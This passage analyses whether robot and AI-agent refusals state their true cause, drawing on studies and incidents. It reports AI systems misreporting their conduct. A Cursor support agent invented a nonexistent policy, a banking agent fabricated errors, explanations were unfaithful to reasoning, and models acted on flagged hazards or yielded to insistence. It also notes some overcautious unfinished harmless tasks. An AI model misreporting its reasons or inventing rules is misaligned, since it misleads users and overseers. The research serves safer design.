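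When people disagree with a refusal, naming the constraint should help them find out who is right, so overrides may go up or down. In Samal and colleagues' trial, some doctors' comments showed informed disagreement. One wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had previously had dangerous swelling from the type of drug the alert recommended. Another wrote "home BP excellent". The alert was specific enough for these doctors to explain why its recommendation was wrong. But the reasons people give may not be true. In the Boston study, prescribers sometimes claimed that a patient had already taken the two drugs together when the records contained no evidence of it.

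People most need to be able to check a robot's reason when they disagree with it, and the people carrying the table could not. A robot that may be wrong should also let people respond to its reason. Otherwise, people who are right will have to override it to get their work done.

Naming the constraint should do least for people who gain by ignoring it. Most of the operators in the German factories, for example, knew about the bypass. Nurses can face the same conflict when ignoring a constraint would help the patient. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of workarounds with medication software, describes them as a tension between following the procedure and being a "good nurse". Someone who already knows they are breaking a rule doesn't need to hear it again. The nearly hard stop in Pennsylvania presumably worked on this group by making an override more trouble than it was worth. Shorter restart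 times or a nearer dolly would instead make compliance easier.

Real cases often combine the motives. The operator at Illiopolis misread the stop, but he may also have failed to check because the stairs were inconvenient. Many German operators saved time by bypassing a guard and also thought the danger was slight. A message about the danger might make such operators less sure that it is slight, but bypassing the guard would still save them time.

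None of these studies sorted its cases this way, so nobody can yet estimate what share of overrides a better message would prevent. Slight and colleagues judged whether overrides were appropriate, not why people made them. An experiment with the crate could separate the motives by varying whether the robot names the weight and limit, whether its scale is correct, and whether the dolly is nearby. If naming the constraint reduced overrides only when the scale was correct, people would be using the reason to judge the refusal. If naming it made no difference, but people overrode the robot much less when the dolly was nearby, buying more dollies would help the warehouse more than explaining refusals.

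## Whether the stated constraint is the one that stopped the action

If a robot refuses to lift a crate and gives the reason as "60 kg, limit 50", the supervisor can take out 10 kg and ask again. The robot will then lift the crate if weight was what stopped it, but otherwise the supervisor has repacked the crate for nothing. Other approaches to refusal also depend on the true reason. Offering a dolly doesn't help if weight was never the problem, a short message is worse than a long one if it keeps the wrong detail, and a manager who wants to redesign the constraint that gets in the way most needs a log that identifies it correctly.

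An interlock can easily report the constraint that stopped the action, because the signal that blocks the action can also log which condition tripped. A language model composes its reason in a separate step, so the reason may not describe what produced the decision.

A faithful explanation names what caused the refusal, but it can still be incorrect. If a robot stops because a faulty scale reads 60 kg for an empty box, the explanation "60 kg, limit 50" is faithful but wrong about the box's weight. An explanation can also be true but unfaithful, as when a robot that stopped because its camera failed cites a crate that really is too heavy.

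The supervisor's repacking is a rough test of whether the explanation is faithful, because it changes only the stated cause and shows whether the refusal goes away. The test can wrongly reject a true explanation if two constraints would each have stopped the robot, as with the crate that was both too heavy and too late for the door.

### A refusal with no single rule behind it

Unlike a refusal caused by an interlock, some refusals have no constraint that the robot could name. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate has a language model classify the instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and score how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it seems. A formula fitted to labelled examples turns these answers into probabilities. The robot's operator sets a loss for each action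 under each condition, and the gate picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the gate puts the chance that an instruction is clear at 90% and the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. With Derner's losses, the calculation is:

| Robot's action | Loss if clear | Loss if unsafe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 20 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 |
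| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 |

The robot delays the action to ask first. No rule forbids the instruction, and it is probably safe. The robot asks because of both the 10% chance that the instruction is unsafe and the loss the operator assigned to executing an unsafe instruction. If the operator had set that loss at 10 instead of 20, executing would have had an expected loss of 1.0, and the robot would have gone ahead on the same evidence. "This may be unsafe" is therefore an incomplete explanation because it omits the size of the loss.

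If the situation can only be clear or unsafe, these losses make the robot execute when the probability of clear is above 18/19 (about 95%) and refuse outright when it is below 40%. A faithful message might be "I'm 90% sure this is safe and I need 95%. Is anyone in the aisle?" Most people would care more about the question than the percentages, because it shows what the robot needs to know before it can act.

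An outright refusal can also have more than one necessary cause. Suppose the probabilities are 25% clear, 40% infeasible and 35% unsafe. Derner's losses for an infeasible instruction are 3 for executing, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. Across all three possibilities, the expected losses are 8.2 for executing, 1.35 for asking and 1.0 for refusing, so the robot refuses. If either doubt were removed and its probability were added to "clear", the robot would ask instead. Either "I can't reach it" or "it's unsafe" alone would therefore be misleading, because the refusal depended on both doubts.

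In tests with three small language models, the gate executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the losses, and an agent with no gate. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, not robots in motion. An engineer can reconstruct the gate's decision exactly from the numbers it leaves. But the account is faithful only down to the probabilities, because the numbers don't show why the model classified the instruction as unsafe in, say, two of its ten answers.

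### Doubt about what an object is

Doubt also led to many refusals in RoboHarm, the benchmark of harmful robot instructions in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. Models refused far less often once they controlled a robot. On the physical robot, the task that drew the most refusals involved a knife and a baby doll. In 69 trials, the model refused before the robot moved. Of these refusals, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, and another 22 on what the act would represent.

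Showing the robot that the object is a doll would resolve the first of these reasons but not the second. If the robot says only that the action "could cause harm", the person can't tell which reason applies. GPT-6 Astra was more specific in a task involving a toaster. Under one control method, it refused in half of its trials, saying that it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool", which tells the person what to check.

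The researchers sorted these refusals by reading transcripts, so the counts describe the reasons the models wrote down, which may not have caused the refusals. The direct test would be to tell the model that the object is a doll and count how many of the 35 refusals disappear. RoboHarm reports a similar test in simulation, where the refusal rate was 18% when the models were given a list of the objects and 19% when they weren't. Those rates pool five tasks, most of which the models hardly ever refused, so they can't establish whether the stated reasons caused the refusals involving the doll.

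A robot can also stop for a reason that has nothing to do with the danger. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm for three household tasks that would each endanger a child or a pet. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials, completed it in four and gave up in the other 11. Each time it gave up, it cited a problem with handling the object, never the hazard. Those reasons were probably true, because the arm was clumsy. An onlooker who saw the arm carry a knife towards the toy basket and stop short could easily have credited the model with good judgement.

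The control software had only one way to stop early, which was meant for goals that "cannot be achieved". If the model had stopped because the goal was dangerous, it would have had to use that same option. Designers who want an agent to report its actual reason for refusing need to provide a separate option for each kind of reason it may have.

When Grover showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times and named the harm in every answer. It accepted all 15 harmless versions. Yet while controlling the arm, it mentioned the harm in its logged reasoning at only three of 464 steps. The explanation it gave when asked was sensible, but the judgement it described had no visible effect on how it controlled the arm. Grover proposes that the control software ask the model this question before the first movement, so that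 a refusal stops the arm. The test used recorded images and one model, and the check has not yet run in a live control loop.

### Refusals that give way to insistence

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives models instructions that are harmless in themselves, but the scene contains a hazard. For example, a person asks a robot to put away supplies that need to stay cold, and one of them is a dangerous bacterial culture that doesn't belong in that fridge. Alt ran eleven such tasks on six models, in settings that ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The 11,480 episodes included harmless controls and versions with a safe alternative.

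The models took the hazardous action in 14% of the relevant episodes in chat and 47% in the simulator. The rate rose by 65 percentage points for the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, but did not measurably increase for the three closed models. However, two of the closed models, both from OpenAI, left at least a fifth of the harmless simulator tasks unfinished.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. The share was 90% in the settings that called for a single answer. It was lower, at 55%, when the model controlled a robot step by step, partly because there was less text to examine. A model can therefore describe a danger accurately and still act, so when it cites a danger in a refusal, that is weak evidence that the danger caused the refusal.

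Alt's test of insistence is more revealing. When a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first by reassuring it, then by claiming authority, and finally by pointing out the downsides of refusing and repeating the request. None of these replies added information about the hazard. After first declining, the models gave way in 10% of chat episodes and in 22% of episodes where they controlled a robot. When they gave way, it was usually after the first reassurance.

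The promise to catch Briggs and Scheutz's robot at the edge of the desk at least addressed the missing support. In Alt's test, the operator did nothing about the hazard given in the model's refusal, so it was still there when the model acted. An interlock set at 10 psi doesn't open at 70 psi because someone repeats the command, but the model's effective release condition was the operator's insistence. A faithful refusal would therefore have been "I won't do this unless you ask again".

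The models differed widely in how often they gave way after declining. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes of step-by-step control, but in another 54 it declined and then gave way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave way in about half of the step-by-step episodes in which it had first declined. In one of them, its reasoning began with "Operator overrides" after the operator's first reply.

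A robot that yields easily also has less reason to ask about an instruction before refusing it. Derner sets the loss for asking about an unsafe instruction at 2 instead of 1 because the person may insist. The extra 1 corresponds to a robot that executes an unsafe instruction one time in 20 after the person confirms it, at a loss of 20. If the robot gave way 22% of the time, as Alt's models did on average, the extra loss would be 4.4, for a total of 5.4. The robot should then refuse outright whenever it is less than about 64% sure that an instruction is clear, instead of less than 40%. This is only an illustration, since Alt's operators could push three times and the models were different.

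Alt suggests that a valid override should include an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard, and that there should be rules about who may give one. This is a good argument for naming the constraint, because people can't acknowledge a hazard that the robot hasn't identified. The acknowledgement could still become a formality, like the "will monitor as recommended" response that Boston prescribers selected but often didn't act on.

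### Research on whether stated reasons match their causes

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its behaviour by introducing a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used hints to influence the answers of two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not a sign of a faithful one. Both models are now old, and the experiment tested how they answered questions rather than how they explained refusals.

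Newer work is less one-sided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states as mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some privileged access. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their own states accurately, but not consistently. The survey also describes experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

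The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from research on refusals themselves. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports experiments on four open-source reasoning models. Fixing a particular piece of written reasoning made the final decision vary much less between runs. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. The written reasoning is therefore part of the cause of the decision in these models. But an opening sentence can change a decision without stating the reason for it, and a robot's user may see only a short message written after the reasoning has ended.

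Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for something like a single, readable switch for refusal inside five models that could either reply in text or issue commands to other software. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe command when the model had tools. The researchers found an internal signal associated with refusal, and lower levels of this signal predicted unsafe commands in all five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of these commands, mostly by stopping the model from issuing any command. The signal could help flag unsafe commands, but it explains only part of what the models did.

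Some robots may have no decision to report. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested four approaches to making such robots hold still when they have no task, and the model did not represent whether anyone had asked it to do anything under any of them. If a robot like this stays still, a language model attached to it could easily compose a reason, but there might be no refusal to explain. The paper argues that the acting model itself should generate a decision about whether to start, so that people can trace each action to that decision.

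A company choosing a robot can't easily look up how faithful the robot's model is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Rules that do not exist

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support, eWeek reports, and "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI agent and had invented the rule. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied, "We have no such policy," according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

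This was a software service and nobody was in physical danger, but the explanation had most of the qualities people want in a refusal. It was short, specific and easy to understand, and it gave a sensible purpose. Customers couldn't check it themselves, and one who believed it would have stopped looking for a fault and might have bought a second subscription.

The way designers restrict an agent can also lead it to invent reasons. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) began with a GPT-4o banking agent that produced three fake error messages after a user threatened it, then carried on as normal. The agent had been told to help, stay in character, withhold billing data until the user had verified their identity, and never reveal its constraints.

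The researchers then recreated the problem in stages. A simulated customer demanded something the agent had no permitted way to provide, and each stage made the agent's position harder, usually by ruling out another honest reply. In the first four stages, when those replies were still available, the agent invented nothing in 360 turns, but it leaked data or dropped its character. Once the researchers removed the data and forbade it to break character, it began to make things up. It told one customer that a hand-off between the records system and a billing module was running late, although its instructions mentioned no such module. It made up details like this in six of eight long sessions.

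The experiment tested one older model under strong pressure. By the later stages, the instructions allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted that it could invent some, so its behaviour was less spontaneous than the paper suggests. The finding that the agent didn't invent obstacles in the first four stages, while it still had something honest to say, is probably more useful to designers.

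The accuracy of the stated constraint matters most to people who want agents to say less. If a robot is told to keep its load limit secret, be helpful and never mention restrictions, it has no true answer to give when a supervisor asks why it has stopped. The designer should supply one, such as "I'm not allowed to give the reason, but the shift manager can."

### Letting a separate layer supply the reason

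The usual remedy is to take the decision, and the reason for it, away from the language model. For the crate, it would work like this:

1. A separate program reads the scale, compares the weight with the load limit and blocks the lift.
2. The same program writes a record with the constraint, the value, the limit and the release condition.
3. The language model turns the record into a sentence.
4. A final check compares the numbers and the constraint in the sentence with the record, and substitutes a fixed message if they differ.

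Like an interlock's log, the record is faithful because the program that writes it also blocked the lift. The model can still present it as "60 kg, limit 50" or write a longer version for a new colleague.

Several systems already contain parts of this design. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, for robots that take spoken or written commands. It applies a fixed list of rules in order and outputs its decision and the rule that triggered it. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a checker that rejects a robot's unsafe plan with a report giving the rule's identifier, the cause, the objects involved and a suggested correction. The report goes back to the planning model, but it contains nearly everything a person would need.

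In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a system in which a model states its reasons for an action, including the rules it relies on, and a server checks them against the real policy. If the model cites a rule that isn't in the policy, the server blocks the action. Of the 136 test scenarios they wrote, 96 were designed to contain a serious contradiction, and the server let none of those through. The system checks reasons for acting, but a similar check on reasons for refusing would have caught Cursor's device rule before the customer saw it. It would not show that a real rule cited by the model had caused the refusal.

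A record from the enforcing layer can also help software agents recover. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares bare denials with denials that include feedback when a guardrail blocks an agent's command. With feedback, blocked commands fell from 983 to 719 across five models, and the agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The recipients were language models, not people, but few experiments come as close to varying only the reason given for a denial.

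One limit of this remedy is that the separate layer may depend on a language model for its facts. SafeGate's rules are fixed, but a language model proposes the hazards, their severity and whether the robot can prevent them. If the model mistakes a doll for an infant, the gate will correctly report which rule fired, but that rule will have been applied to false facts. A scale measures weight without a language model, so the method is most trustworthy for constraints that a sensor can measure.

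The model that writes the explanation can also introduce errors. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) studied software that recognises emotions in faces and names the facial movements it based its judgment on. When the researchers removed one of those movements from the text generator's input, the generator dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. It had learned which movements usually go together and kept naming them. The problem largely went away when the researchers built the generator so that it could hardly name an inactive movement. A robot that has refused a hundred crates for their weight might likewise give weight as the reason for the next refusal, even if another constraint stopped it. The check in the fourth step is meant to catch this.

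Checking that a stated reason is true does not show whether another reason was left out. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how 20 language models explain denials by rule-based systems, such as those that decide eligibility for benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. The model's explanation included only the assets. If the family had spent those down and reapplied, they would have been denied again because of the home. In 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, changing the cited facts could not reverse the decision.

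Arunkumar V gave three of the models the rules and asked what the person should change, and only 25% to 34% of the explanations covered enough for any change to succeed. When the models received every reason from the decision program, an average of 95% covered enough. The models did less well when they received only the smallest sufficient change, and their advice then worked as written in only 30% to 69% of cases. The enforcing layer should therefore pass on every constraint that blocks the action, and the final check should look for omissions as well as errors.

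Several layers may be able to refuse a command. The planning model can decline before the command reaches the gate, and the model's provider may run its own filter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, such filters blocked 2% of the requests with an error and no message from the model. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes people who had authorised a coding agent to delete particular files and saw only "blocked by policy". The message named no rule, and the users had no way to approve the action. They couldn't tell which control had blocked the deletion, so they didn't know which setting to change. A robot with several safeguards should identify the one that stopped the action.

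A separate layer can enforce only the constraints that somebody has written down. Alt points out that no specification can list every context in which an ordinary action becomes dangerous, and the hazards in SayDo were mostly of that kind. When a hazard isn't in SafeGate's library, SafeGate stops and asks the user to write a new entry, which is cautious but slow. A robot that relies on a model's judgement in such cases can at least say, "No fixed limit blocks this. My planning model judged it unsafe because there may be a person behind the rack." The supervisor then knows to look behind the rack, and knows that the reason came from a model and not from a sensor.
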